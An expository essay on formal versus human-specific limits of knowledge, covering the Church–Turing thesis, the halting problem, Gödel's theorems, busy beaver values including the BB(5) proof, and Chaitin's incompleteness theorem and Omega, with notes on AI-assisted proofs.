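# Formal Limits on Knowledge and Limits Specific to Human Minds

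## What it means for something to be unknowable

Mathematical logic, computer science, physics and philosophy all study the limits of knowledge. Some limits hold for any reasoner because they follow from a theorem or a law of nature. Others hold only for people, because human brains are slow, have small memories and evolved for other tasks. A superhuman AI, meaning a physically possible computing system that outperforms all people at intellectual work, could overcome the second kind of limit but not the first.

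Two problems from logic show the contrast. Propositional logic deals with simple statements joined by "and", "or" and "not". One can use a truth table to find out whether a formula such as "A or not A" is true whatever its parts mean. The table lists every way of making the parts true or false, and one checks the formula on each row. This method always gives an answer, but each additional part doubles the number of rows. A formula with 30 parts needs 1,073,741,824 rows, which would take a person 34 years to check at one row a second without sleeping, and a laptop seconds or minutes.

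First-order logic adds "every" and "some", along with relations between things, so it can express statements like "every number has a larger one". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), the German mathematicians David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann said in 1928 that the main problem of mathematical logic was to find a method for determining whether any given formula of this logic is provable. They expected such a method to exist, but the American logician Alonzo Church proved that none does. A few months later, the British mathematician Alan Turing proved the same result in a different way in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). A faster computer would not help, because the proof applies to programs with any speed or memory. The result is closely related to the halting problem, the problem of determining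 whether a given program will ever stop.

### Kinds of limit

| Kind of limit | Where it comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | A theorem of logic or mathematics; it binds every reasoner that meets the theorem's assumptions | No program determines, for every formula of first-order logic, whether it is provable |
| Physical | The laws of nature; it binds every observer or machine in the universe | Nobody can observe what lies beyond the edge of the visible universe |
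| Resource | The time, memory or energy available; it recedes as these grow | A truth table for 300 statements has more rows than the visible universe has atoms |
| Human-specific | The make-up of human minds; it need not bind a different mind | Nobody can tell a row of sixteen nines from a row of fifteen at a glance |
| Conjectured | Experts believe in it, but nobody has proved it | No program tests every formula of propositional logic quickly |

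The nines are Turing's own example. The conjectured limit concerns the same formulas as the truth tables. Some programs can test a formula without writing out the whole table, often in far fewer steps. One form of the question that computer scientists call P versus NP is whether any program can test every formula in a number of steps that never exceeds a fixed power of the formula's length. They generally assume that no such program exists, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in a 2023 revision, describes this assumption as standard but unproved. Proving it would establish a formal limit, while finding such a program would show that the conjectured limit does not exist.

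One task can also run into different limits as it grows. A clerk can't complete a truth table for thirty statements, and no machine can complete one for three hundred, but no theorem rules out finding the answer in either case.

### Turing machines and what a person can calculate

To prove that no method exists, Turing had to define exactly what a method is. He based his definition on a person calculating by fixed rules. In 1936, a clerk who did this work was called a "computer".

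A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, each of them blank or marked with one symbol from a finite list. The machine scans one square at a time and is always in one of finitely many conditions. For each pairing of condition and scanned symbol, a fixed table lays down what happens next: the machine may print or erase a symbol, move one square left or right, and pass into a new condition. The tape never runs out. Turing's first example starts on a blank tape and prints 0 1 0 1 without end, on every other square:

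| Condition | Action | Next condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Print 0, move right | 2 |
| 2 | Move right | 3 |
| 3 | Print 1, move right | 4 |
| 4 | Move right | 1 |

The empty squares in between are for rough notes, which only more complicated machines need. Machines with longer tables can compute the digits of π or carry out any program that a programmer can write today. Turing also designed a universal machine, which reads the table of any other machine from its own tape and then does what that machine would do. It is the logical model of the programmable computer.

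Each machine's table is a finite string of symbols, so one can number the tables 1, 2, 3 and so on. Georg Cantor proved in 1874 that no such numbering can include every infinite decimal. There are therefore decimals that no machine can print.

The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can carry out any calculation that a person can do by rote. "By rote" means that the person follows a finite number of exact instructions, which lead to the result in a finite number of steps if he makes no mistake. He needs no equipment except paper and pencil, and no insight or ingenuity.

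Turing defended the thesis by reducing the clerk's work to its essentials. The clerk writes on squared paper. He can use only finitely many symbols, because an infinite set would include some that differed by arbitrarily little. He can see no more than a fixed number of squares at once and can shift his gaze no more than a fixed distance at a time. He must read anything longer piece by piece. For example, a reader looking up "Theorem 157767733443477" would have to compare the number digit by digit. The clerk's state of mind and the symbols in front of him determine what he does next. Turing took the number of these states to be finite as well, because infinitely many would include some too similar to tell apart.

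Each of these features has a counterpart in a machine. The tape corresponds to the paper, and the machine's conditions correspond to the clerk's states of mind. The machine scans one by one the squares that the clerk sees several at a time.

Turing gave a second version of this argument that leaves out states of mind, which may look like the weak point of the first. Suppose the clerk leaves after every step and forgets the whole job. Before leaving, he writes a note with instructions for carrying out the next step and writing the next note. The note and the symbols on the paper then contain everything the calculation requires, so a machine can work from them just as well.

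The logician Robin Gandy thought that Turing's argument moved too quickly from two-dimensional paper to a one-dimensional tape. Kurt Gödel objected that a mind in use keeps developing, so the number of its states might grow without limit. But Gödel also accepted Turing's analysis of mechanical procedures as correct beyond doubt. The two positions are compatible because someone whose rules change as he thinks is no longer following a mechanical procedure. Turing regarded every argument for the thesis as an appeal to intuition, though some later logicians, including Saul Kripke, have argued that a proof is possible. Perhaps the best evidence for the thesis is that Church arrived at exactly the same class of calculations using definitions that do not mention machines.

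Conversely, a person can do any calculation a machine can by working through the machine's table line by line with a pencil, an eraser and enough paper. Turing wrote in 1948 that such a person "is in effect a universal machine". A patient person with unlimited paper and a computer with unlimited memory can therefore carry out the same calculations, so a proof that no program can do a job also proves that nobody can do it by rote.

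People and computers still differ enormously in speed. In 1947 Turing expected the ACE, an early electronic computer, to do the work of about 10,000 clerks, and an ordinary processor now performs billions of operations a second. They also differ in memory, since nobody has unlimited paper and a person takes in only a few symbols at a time. The Church–Turing thesis concerns carrying out a method, not finding one, and whoever thought of the truth table was not working by rote. Two reasoners who can follow all the same instructions may therefore come to know very different amounts if one finds good methods and short proofs much sooner.

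The Church–Turing thesis also does not cover every conceivable machine. In 1980 Gandy separated it from the much stronger claim that a Turing machine can calculate whatever any machine can. The corresponding claim that no physical process can compute anything a Turing machine cannot is now usually called the physical Church–Turing thesis. Its truth depends on the laws of physics, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats closely related claims as open questions. Turing's theorem applies to programs and to people who follow rules, but extending it to every device that anyone could build requires the physical thesis as an additional premise.

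### Formal systems

Mathematical knowledge rests on proof, and a formal system makes proof mechanical. Such a system consists of axioms and rules of inference, chosen so that a machine can check whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step obeys a rule. A machine can therefore check any finished proof, and it can list every theorem of the system by going through all possible proofs in order of length.

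This gives only half of what Hilbert wanted. The search eventually finds a proof of any formula that has one, but it runs forever if there is none, and its failure so far never shows that no proof exists. No program for first-order logic can both confirm every provable formula and reject every unprovable one. Logicians call a class of yes-or-no questions undecidable when, as here, no single program answers every one of them correctly.

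Logicians call a statement "independent" of a set of axioms if the axioms can neither prove nor refute it. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, in the form J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, shows that every formal system that is consistent (it never proves both a statement and its negation) and includes a modest amount of arithmetic leaves some statement in its own language independent. This is true even of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, from which nearly all of mathematics follows.

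A statement is unprovable only relative to a system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* lists as a common misunderstanding the idea that the theorem reveals truths which cannot be proved at all. Adding the missing statement as an axiom gives a larger system that proves it in one line. The theorem does not settle whether anybody has good reason to believe the new axiom.

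### Limits of a particular kind of mind

A theorem about programs holds whether they run on silicon or brain tissue. Other limits depend on the kind of mind, and the philosopher Colin McGinn introduced the idea of cognitive closure to describe them in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if and only if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to grasping that property or understanding that theory. Monkeys may be able to grasp properties that rats cannot, and people may be able to grasp some that monkeys cannot. A property can be real even if a mind is closed to it, just as ultraviolet light is real although people cannot see it. A creature might also recognise a problem but be unable, even in principle, to formulate the solution. McGinn credits the general view to the linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Jerry Fodor.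 He proposes that humans are cognitively closed to the property of the brain that accounts for consciousness.

In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, the philosophers Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry (2017) set three conditions for cognitive closure. The obstacle must lie in the mind trying to know, it must hold in principle rather than result from a lack of time or money, and it must be complete, so that no true theory of the matter is within reach. These conditions exclude physical limits. An extraterrestrial in our position could not see past the edge of the visible universe either, however good its brain, and even a godlike mind could not predict with certainty the outcome of a process that nothing determines in advance.

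"Understanding" can mean two things. *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) calls having an accurate theory of some part of the world "representational access", and grasping that theory intuitively "imaginative understanding". People can have the first without the second. Mathematicians know that a tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of the cube, has 16 corners, 32 edges and 24 square faces, and they can work out its symmetries, but they cannot picture it as they can a cube. Quantum mechanics yields extremely accurate predictions, yet the physicist Richard Feynman thought it safe to say that nobody understood it. *Human intelligence* (Boudry, 2019) takes an extreme example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, in which a supercomputer calculates that the answer to the ultimate question is 42, and nobody understands what that means. People can also grasp a false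 theory perfectly, such as Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the Sun goes round the Earth.

Whether something is unknowable to humans also depends on what tools they may use. Humans cannot see ultraviolet light with the naked eye, but instruments convert it into something they can see. No scientist can hold the workings of the climate in her head, so scientists build mathematical models and run them on computers. People can also understand more together than alone. Probably no single physicist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, but the scientific community does. Boudry and colleagues therefore distinguish the limits of unaided brains from those of brains with tools. They add that progress may slow at a human limit rather than stop, with each advance taking more effort than the last.

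### Four questions to ask of any limit

A claim that something is unknowable may be proved or only conjectured. A proof settles the matter only for whatever meets its assumptions. Expert opinion is weaker evidence, even when the experts are very good. In 1928 Hilbert and Ackermann were confident that first-order logic had a decision method, but in 1936 Church and Turing independently proved that it has none.

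A claim that something is unknowable may concern a whole class of questions or a single question. An undecidability theorem shows that no single method answers every question in a class, but it doesn't show that any particular question in the class is unanswerable. Turing described an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s that no machine can print, and remarked that people might still calculate any given number of its figures, "but not by a uniform process". Every so often they would need an essentially new method to go further. For a single yes-or-no question, a program that gives the right answer always exists in a trivial sense, because one program prints "yes", another prints "no", and one of them must be correct, but the difficulty is knowing which.

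A limit on knowledge may apply to every program, to every physical system, to everyone who reasons from certain axioms, or only to a human being without a computer.

Despite these limits, a good deal often remains attainable. First-order logic has no decision method, but the part of it that uses only one-place predicates ("x is red", but not "x is larger than y") has one, as Leopold Löwenheim's work showed in 1915. Alfred Tarski showed in 1948 that a program can settle every first-order statement of Euclidean geometry. Even where no decision method exists, a search through all possible proofs will eventually find any proof that exists, and a faster or more inventive reasoner will have found more proofs by any given date.

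## The busy beaver function and the halting problem

To prove his theorem about first-order logic, Turing first proved that no machine can always determine, from another machine's table, what the other machine will eventually do. He then showed how to write such predictions as formulas of first-order logic, so a decision method for those formulas would have produced a machine that his first proof rules out. Textbooks now usually state his result about machines as the theorem that no program solves the halting problem.

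It is often easy to tell whether a program will halt, as with one that prints a single word and stops or one that only repeats the same instruction. Other programs are harder to judge. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A program that tests these numbers in order and stops at the first exception will halt only if the conjecture is false. Anyone who could settle every halting question could therefore settle this conjecture, along with any other that a single checkable counterexample would refute.

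### Why no program decides halting

1. Suppose someone has written a program H that takes any program and any input and always reports correctly whether the program halts on that input.
2. A program is a string of text, so it can serve as input to another program or to itself. Use H to write a new program, D. Given the text of a program P, D runs H to find out whether P halts on its own text. If the answer is yes, D goes into an endless loop. If the answer is no, D stops.
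3. Now run D on its own text. If H reports that D will halt, D loops forever. If H reports that D will loop forever, D halts. H is wrong either way, so no such program exists.

The argument assumes only that H is a program that always gives the right answer. It holds however intelligent H's author is, so the theorem applies to any program a superhuman AI might write, and to the AI itself if it runs on an ordinary computer.

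Turing argued slightly differently in 1936. He asked whether a given machine would go on printing digits forever, and he supposed that some machine could test for this. He then designed another machine that goes through all possible tables in order and uses the test to pick out those that print forever. It computes and prints the first digit of the first such table's output, the second digit of the second's, and so on. When it reaches its own table, it has to work out what it will itself print at that point, which requires the same calculation again, without end. It therefore prints nothing more, although the test classed it as a machine that prints forever.

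The theorem allows programs that decide halting in many cases. If a particular H fails on some D, a programmer can add D to H as a special case, but the improved program will then fail on some other input. Halting is also easier to confirm than not halting. If a program halts, running it for long enough will show this, but a program that has run for a billion years might still halt later.

### The busy beaver function

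In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó, looking for a very simple example of a function that no program can compute, found one in a contest between Turing machines. Each machine has n states, which Turing called conditions, starts on a tape filled with 0s, and can write only 0 or 1. The busy beaver function, BB(n), is the largest number of steps that any of these machines takes before halting, excluding those that run forever.

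This two-state machine halts after six steps, leaving four 1s on the tape:

| State | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Write 1, move right, go to B | Write 1, move left, go to B |
| B | Write 1, move left, go to A | Write 1, move right, halt |

The longest-running two-state machine that halts takes six steps, so BB(2) = 6. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) give the first four values as 1, 6, 21 and 107 in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*.

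Every BB(n) is a definite number because there are only finitely many machines of each size. A table for n states has 2n entries. Each entry either halts the machine or holds one of 4n instructions (two symbols to write, two directions to move and n states to enter), so there are (4n + 1)²ⁿ possible tables. For five states, that is 16,679,880,978,201.

No program can compute BB(n) for every n, because such a program would solve the halting problem. To find out whether a five-state machine halts, one could run it for BB(5) steps. If it was still running after that, it would never halt. An overestimate of BB(5) would also work, so no computable function can exceed BB(n) for every n.

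BB eventually exceeds every computable function and stays above it. Suppose f is a computable function that never decreases. We can build a machine that uses n states to write n marks on the tape, and c more states to calculate f(2n) from those marks and then run for more than f(2n) steps before halting, where c depends on f but not on n. This machine has n + c states, so BB(n + c) is greater than f(2n). Once n is at least as large as c, f(2n) is at least as large as f(n + c), so BB(n + c) is greater than f(n + c). If f sometimes decreases, the same argument works with f(n) replaced by the largest value f takes up to n.

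### Gödel's theorems from the halting problem

Gödel proved his incompleteness theorems in 1931, before Turing machines existed, but incompleteness also follows quickly from the halting problem. Take a formal system such as ZFC that can express statements of the form "program P halts" and can follow a computation step by step. Assume that the system is sound, meaning that everything it proves about whole numbers and programs is true. Suppose also that for every program it proves either that the program halts or that it doesn't. A program could then decide any halting question by going through the system's proofs in order until it found one that answered the question. The search would always end, and soundness would guarantee a correct answer. Since no program can decide every halting question, the system must leave some of them open.

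The program in that open question never halts. If it did halt, the system could prove this by listing every step of the run. So the statement that this program runs forever is true, but the system cannot prove it. Rosser's version of the first incompleteness theorem assumes only consistency, which is weaker than soundness, but needs a more intricate argument.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem says that no consistent formal system with a modest amount of arithmetic can prove its own consistency. One proof uses a program Q that refers to its own text. Q searches the system's proofs for a proof that Q never halts, and halts if it finds one. If Q halted, the system could prove both that Q never halts and, by setting out the run, that Q halts, so it would be inconsistent. If the system is consistent, then, Q never halts, and the system cannot prove this, because Q would find the proof and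 halt. The system can carry out this reasoning itself and prove that if it is consistent, Q never halts. If it could also prove its own consistency, it could prove that Q never halts, which a consistent system cannot do.

The same kind of reasoning limits how many values of the busy beaver function a fixed method can find. Suppose a program printed only true statements of the form "BB(n) = k", for infinitely many values of n. To decide whether a machine with 100 states halts, one could wait until the program printed the value for 100 states or more and then run the machine for that many steps. That would solve the halting problem, so any program that prints only true values can print only finitely many of them. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, a page kept by busy beaver researchers, says that for each sound formal system there is a number of states at or above which the system can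 prove no value of BB. The same limit applies to an AI that runs as a program and makes no mistakes about BB, even if it keeps inventing new axioms. Philosophers dispute whether human minds are exempt.

### The fifth value

This does not prevent anyone from finding a particular value, though experts have been pessimistic about that too. In 1963 Radó called the problem for four states "entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady published a proof that BB(4) = 107 in 1983. He had satisfied himself from what he called "voluminous printouts" that the last unsettled machines would never stop. In 1990 he predicted that nobody would ever prove that BB(5) = 47,176,870.

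By then the number was already familiar. Uwe Schult had won a contest in Dortmund in 1983 with a five-state machine that halts after 134,467 steps, and in 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found one that halts after 47,176,870. A single halting machine establishes a lower bound, a value that the maximum number of steps cannot fall below. To prove that the bound is exact, researchers had to show that every other five-state machine either halts no later or never halts.

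In 2022 the computer scientist Tristan Stérin set up bbchallenge.org, a website where volunteers could work on the problem together. Hundreds of people joined. Most had no academic post, and some never gave their names.

As Blanchard and colleagues explain, the proof begins by reducing the number of machines. It starts with an empty table and runs the machine until it reaches a missing entry. It then makes a copy of the machine for each instruction that could fill the gap and continues with each copy. It leaves unused entries blank and treats machines that differ only in their state names, or in swapping left and right, as the same. That leaves 181,385,789 machines. A person who looked at each for one second would need almost six years.

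The volunteers then wrote programs they called deciders. Each decider can prove that machines of a certain type halt or never halt, and leaves the rest undecided. Some detect loops. Most of the others look for a set of tape patterns that includes the starting pattern but no pattern on which the machine halts. The set must also be closed, meaning that each step from a pattern in the set leads to another pattern in it. A machine with such a set can never halt, even if nobody can describe exactly what it does.

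No decider worked on thirteen of the machines, so each needed its own proof. One of them runs for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into a repeating pattern, so no computer could have found the pattern by running the machine one step at a time. The proof for another is almost 7,000 lines of code.

In spring 2024 a volunteer known as mxdys released a complete proof in Coq (now called Rocq), a program that checks every step of a formal argument. Readers have to trust Coq, but they don't have to trust a printout or anyone's judgment, as readers of Brady's paper did. The group took more than a year to write up the proof for human readers. According to the February 2026 issue of BusyBeaverWiki's monthly bulletin, *TMBR* ("This Month in Beaver Research"), the computer science conference STOC accepted the paper for its June 2026 meeting.

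Brady's prediction failed because faster computers dealt with the large number of machines that had to be checked to find BB(5), and cleverer methods dealt with the few difficult ones.

### The sixth value

BB(6) is far larger. In June 2025 mxdys found a six-state machine that runs for more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.10 steps before halting, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*. The double arrow stands for a tower of powers, so 10↑↑4 is 10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10. In the new bound, the value of a tower of about eight tens is the height of a second tower of tens, and the value of the second is the height of a third. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) notes that writing such numbers out in standard notation is physically impossible. Nobody ran the machine to the end. Researchers find rules that summarize what such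 a machine does over longer and longer stretches, and calculate from those. The physical limit on writing out BB(6) doesn't prevent anyone from proving which machine wins.

According to the lists on BusyBeaverWiki, there were 1,458,704 six-state machines in May 2023 for which nobody knew whether they would halt. By 30 October 2026, 608 remained, counting machines as one if settling whether one halts also settles it for the other.

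The best known of these is Antihydra, which mxdys singled out in June 2024. Its behaviour can be reproduced by a simple calculation that starts with the number 8 and a counter at 0. Each step adds 2 to the counter if the number is even or subtracts 1 if it is odd, then increases the number by half its value, rounded down. The numbers run 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, and the counter goes to 2, 4, 6, 5, 7, 9, 11, 10. Antihydra halts if the counter ever reaches −1, which would mean that odd numbers had turned up more than twice as often as even ones.

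This resembles the Collatz problem, which asks whether every starting number eventually leads to 1 if one repeatedly halves it when it is even, and triples it and adds 1 when it is odd. Both procedures are easy to carry out, and both produce a pattern of odd and even numbers that looks random. If Antihydra's numbers were odd or even with equal probability, like coin tosses, the counter would rise by half a point per step on average. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* reports that after 2³⁸ steps, or about 275 billion, the counter had passed 2³⁷. A random process that had climbed so high would have less than one chance in 10²⁸ ⁰⁰⁰ ⁰⁰⁰ ⁰⁰⁰ of ever falling back to −1. Researchers call such machines "probviously" non-halting, a blend of "probably" and "obviously".

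That is excellent evidence but not a proof, because the sequence isn't random. The science writer Brubaker, in *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra*, judges that the question is beyond every known mathematical technique. Nobody can determine BB(6) without answering it. But nobody has proved that ZFC can't settle Antihydra, and a proof may only require an idea that no one has had yet.

AI has already sped up work on the easier machines. The number of unsettled six-state machines fell by 327 in the first eight months of 2026 and by 391 in the next two. The September issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) cites the growing use of AI as a large factor in that month's progress. In August, mxdys used a language model to produce proofs for 20 machines and credited it with 32 other formal proofs.

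AI has also settled some related problems. In March 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 proved that the last 140 unsettled programs of length 21 in Fractran, a miniature programming language, never halt. BusyBeaverWiki's August bulletin, *TMBR* (2026), reports that a contributor called carrino used Claude that month to complete the proof that the "beeping" busy beaver function has a value of 32,779,478 for four states. That function measures how long a machine can run before it abandons one of its states for good.

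### How many values ZFC can prove

The second incompleteness theorem makes it possible to build a particular machine that is too hard for ZFC. The machine goes through all proofs from the ZFC axioms and halts if it comes to a proof that 0 = 1. If ZFC is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZFC cannot prove that it does. Nor can ZFC prove the value of BB for that number of states. From the value, one could prove the consistency of ZFC by checking that the machine had not halted after that many steps. The smaller the machine, the earlier ZFC must fail. BusyBeaverWiki lists the records, including these:

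| Date | States | Who found the machine |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | 7,910 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson |
| May 2016 | 748 | Stefan O'Rear |
| July 2023 | 745 | Johannes Riebel |
| July 2024 | 643 | Rohan Ridenour |
| August 2025 | 432 | Andrew J. Wade |
| 11 October 2026 | 335 | Jeff Ketchersid |
| 13 October 2026 | 254 | Mira, using ChatGPT |
| 19 October 2026 | 230 | Elliot Glazer, using ChatGPT |
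| 21 October 2026 | 215 | Vladimir Reshetnikov |

The figure 748 is still widely quoted because Riebel explained O'Rear's machine in detail in a bachelor's thesis at the University of Augsburg, *The Undecidability of BB(748)*. Riebel also removed three states from the machine, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson mentioned in *Life, blogging, and the Busy Beaver function go on*. The last three machines in the table have formal proofs that people wrote with Claude's help.

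ZFC can prove the value of BB(5), since the Coq proof uses no method beyond ZFC. The first value that ZFC cannot prove lies somewhere from BB(6) to BB(215). The upper end depends on how compactly people and AIs can program a Turing machine, so the true threshold may be much lower. Aaronson conjectured in 2020 that ZFC already fails by BB(20), and that Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, fails by BB(10). After the new bound for BB(6) in 2025, he told a reader in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that he should probably lower his own estimate.

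One theory may be able to prove that a machine never halts when another cannot. A passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon describes a 192-state machine that a contributor found in November 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The machine halts if and only if New Foundations, an alternative set theory, is inconsistent. If New Foundations is consistent, it cannot prove that the machine never halts. ZFC can, because it is the stronger theory and can prove New Foundations consistent. The machine therefore doesn't replace the record-holder for ZFC, although it has fewer states.

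In the same way, ZFC with the added axiom "ZFC is consistent" can prove that Reshetnikov's 215-state machine runs forever. The enlarged system needs a further axiom to prove that a machine searching for contradictions in that system runs forever, and no program can generate correct axioms that settle whether every machine halts. But for any particular machine, some true axiom is enough to settle the question, and a reasoner with better mathematical judgment than ours might find good reasons to accept axioms that we would not think of.

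### Finding a value and proving it

A program can arrive at the correct value of BB(n) for any n without anyone being able to tell that it has. The program runs all the n-state machines in parallel and displays the longest run among those that have halted so far. The displayed number never goes down, and it eventually reaches BB(n). But other machines are still running at that point, and an observer can't tell whether one of them will halt after a longer run. Marxen and Buntrock had the right number for five states in 1989, but it took another 35 years to prove that no other five-state machine would beat it.

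## Chaitin's number and data that cannot be compressed

The gap between finding a value and proving it also appears in the search for the shortest description of some data. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 can be described briefly as "print 01 half a million times". The results of a million coin tosses probably have no description much shorter than the full list. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently formalized this difference. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints the string and halts.

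This length depends on the programming language, but the difference between two languages is limited. Suppose the shortest Python program for some string is 3,000 bits long. A programmer can write a Python interpreter in Lisp and attach the Python program to it. If the interpreter takes 100,000 bits, the string's complexity in Lisp is at most about 103,000 bits. The same interpreter works for every string, so a string's complexity in Lisp never exceeds its complexity in Python by more than about 100,000 bits. A Lisp interpreter written in Python sets a similar limit in the other direction. As Bédard (2025) explains in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, the extra length may be large, but it hardly matters for very long strings. For short strings, the choice of language can matter a great deal.

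### Most strings have no short description

There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2⁹⁷⁹ = 2⁹⁸⁰ − 1 programs shorter than 980 bits, and each prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, has a program more than 20 bits shorter than itself. The same calculation works for strings of any length, and it also shows that every length has at least one string with no shorter program. Compression software is useful only because the files people want to store, such as texts and pictures, are full of patterns that almost all strings lack.

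A string can look random and still be produced by a short program. In Bédard's example, Alice wants to send Bob the first ten billion digits of π. The digits, and groups of digits of the same length, all occur about equally often, so a code based on their frequencies needs more than 33 billion bits. Alice can instead send the formula π = 4(1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …) and tell Bob how many digits to work out, which takes a few lines.

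### Chaitin's incompleteness theorem

One can show that a string has low complexity by producing a short program and running it, but showing that no shorter program exists is much harder. As with the busy beaver function, running all programs in parallel eventually finds the right answer, in this case the shortest program that outputs the string, but no general method can rule out all the shorter programs that are still running.

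In the mid-1970s Chaitin proved that any given set of axioms can rule them out only up to a certain length. His proof adapts a paradox named after G. G. Berry, about "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less". That phrase has 19 syllables, so it seems to describe a number that has no such description. Chaitin replaced the vague idea of a description with a program, and the paradox became a proof:

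1. Take a theory such as ZFC, assume that it is sound, and choose a number k. Write a program that goes through all the theory's proofs until it finds one showing that some particular string has complexity greater than k. The program then prints that string and halts.
2. The program has to contain the theory's axioms and rules, instructions for the search, and the number k. Suppose, purely for illustration, that everything except k takes 5,000 bits. Set k at 6,000, which takes only 13 bits to write in binary. The whole program is then well under 6,000 bits long.
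3. If the search succeeded, a program of fewer than 6,000 bits would print a string that no program of 6,000 bits or fewer can print. The search therefore never succeeds, and the theory cannot prove that any particular string has complexity greater than 6,000.

Suppose someone tosses a coin 10,000 times and writes down the results. By the counting argument, the chance that this string has a complexity of 6,000 or less is below one in 10¹²⁰³, so anyone can be practically certain that its complexity is higher. ZFC cannot prove this for that string or any other specific string. It can prove that nearly all strings of 10,000 bits have complexity above 6,000, because it can prove the counting argument.

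The same reasoning applies to an AI that runs as a program, takes in no outside data and makes no false claims about complexity. It can never show that a string's complexity is much greater than the length of its own program. That program might be trillions of bits long, but an AI that accepts only proofs from ZFC is still subject to ZFC's much lower limit.

### Laws hidden in data

A scientific law often compresses observations. An astronomer can replace centuries of planetary positions with the law of gravitation, the planets' masses, their positions and speeds on one date, and a list of small measurement errors. Solomonoff came to the subject through the problem of inferring general rules from data.

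Bédard calls a program "elegant" if no shorter program has the same output. There are infinitely many elegant programs, but a given theory can prove only finitely many of them to be elegant, and none much longer than the theory's complexity. So if the shortest known program for a body of data is longer than that limit, nobody can use the theory to prove that it is the shortest possible. No general method, whether used by a person or an AI, can certify that random-looking data follow no law.

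It is much easier to confirm that a proposed law fits the data than to prove that no law does. A person who sees ten billion digits from somewhere in the middle of π may find no pattern in them, but a computer can check the source once somebody suggests it. An AI that tested far more hypotheses than people can, or better ones, might find laws that scientists had missed. People could then run the shorter program and compare its output with the data, even if they could never have written it themselves. How many such laws remain to be found cannot be inferred from Chaitin's theorem.

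The problem also changes if one ignores programs that run for too long. A computer could in principle run every program of up to 100 bits for a million steps and check whether any of them prints certain data. There are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ such programs, and testing a billion a second would take about 80 trillion years. This is a resource limit, and better search methods might avoid much of the work. A short law may still take a long time to produce predictions, but that is a question of computational irreducibility rather than program length.

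### Omega

Chaitin also defined a number that contains the answers to all halting questions. Imagine a computer that asks for its program one bit at a time, with someone tossing a coin to supply each bit. Its programs are self-delimiting, which means that the computer can tell where a program ends, so no complete program is the beginning of another. Omega is the probability that the computer eventually halts. A particular three-bit program comes up one time in eight, so it adds 1/8 to Omega if it halts. In general:

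Ω = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p that halt

Omega is the probability that an endless series of coin tosses begins with a program that halts. People usually describe it as the probability that a random program halts, but Salehi (2023) argues in *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability* that no way of assigning probabilities to the finite programs themselves gives Omega this meaning.

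Anyone who knew the first n bits of Omega could find out which programs of up to n bits halt. They would run all programs in parallel and add each program's share to a total when it halted. Eventually the total would reach the number formed by those n bits. Any program of up to n bits still running at that point would never halt, because its share of at least 1/2ⁿ would push the total above Omega.

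The first few thousand bits of Chaitin's number would be enough to settle Goldbach's conjecture, since a program of that length can search for a counterexample. They would also reveal whether ZFC can prove or refute many other statements, because a short program can look for a proof or a refutation and halt if it finds either. But Calude, Dinneen and Shu point out in *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness* that the time needed to extract the answers grows faster than any computable function of the number of bits. Even someone who obtained 10,000 correct bits could not use most of them.

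The first n bits of Omega have no description much shorter than n bits. A program containing a description of those bits could work out everything that programs of up to n bits print, and then print the first string missing from that list. This string has complexity greater than n, so the program must be longer than n bits. Everything in the program except the description is a fixed set of instructions, so the description cannot be much shorter than n bits. ZFC, if sound, can therefore determine only finitely many bits of Omega. For one machine that Chaitin programmed in a dialect of Lisp, a theory can determine at most 15,328 bits more than its own complexity.

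Each suitable computer has its own Omega. In 2002 Calude and colleagues determined the first 64 bits for a simple imaginary computer, a register machine adapted from one of Chaitin's. They ran all its programs of up to 84 bits for at most 100 instructions and proved that those still running would never halt. The other 3,199,833 programs halted. This did not establish the first 84 bits of Omega, because the very many longer programs could together add enough to change them. The team proved that the longer programs add less than 2⁻⁶⁸ in total, which made the first 64 bits certain after allowing for carrying.

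In 2007 Calude and Dinneen, in *Exact Approximations of Omega Numbers*, found 43 and 40 bits of Omega for two versions of a more compact machine. MathWorld gives the 40 bits as 0.0001000000010000101001110111000011111010, so this machine halts on a little over 6 per cent of programs generated by coin tosses. Stephen Wolfram had the digits engraved on a medallion for Chaitin's sixtieth birthday.

Chaitin has proposed measuring human intellectual progress by the number of bits of Omega that current mathematical theories can determine. The measure would depend heavily on which machine is used to define Omega. The logician Robert Solovay constructed a machine for which ZFC cannot determine a single bit of Omega. According to Calude and colleagues, the same number is also the Omega of other machines, and ZFC may be able to determine more of its bits if it is defined using one of those machines.

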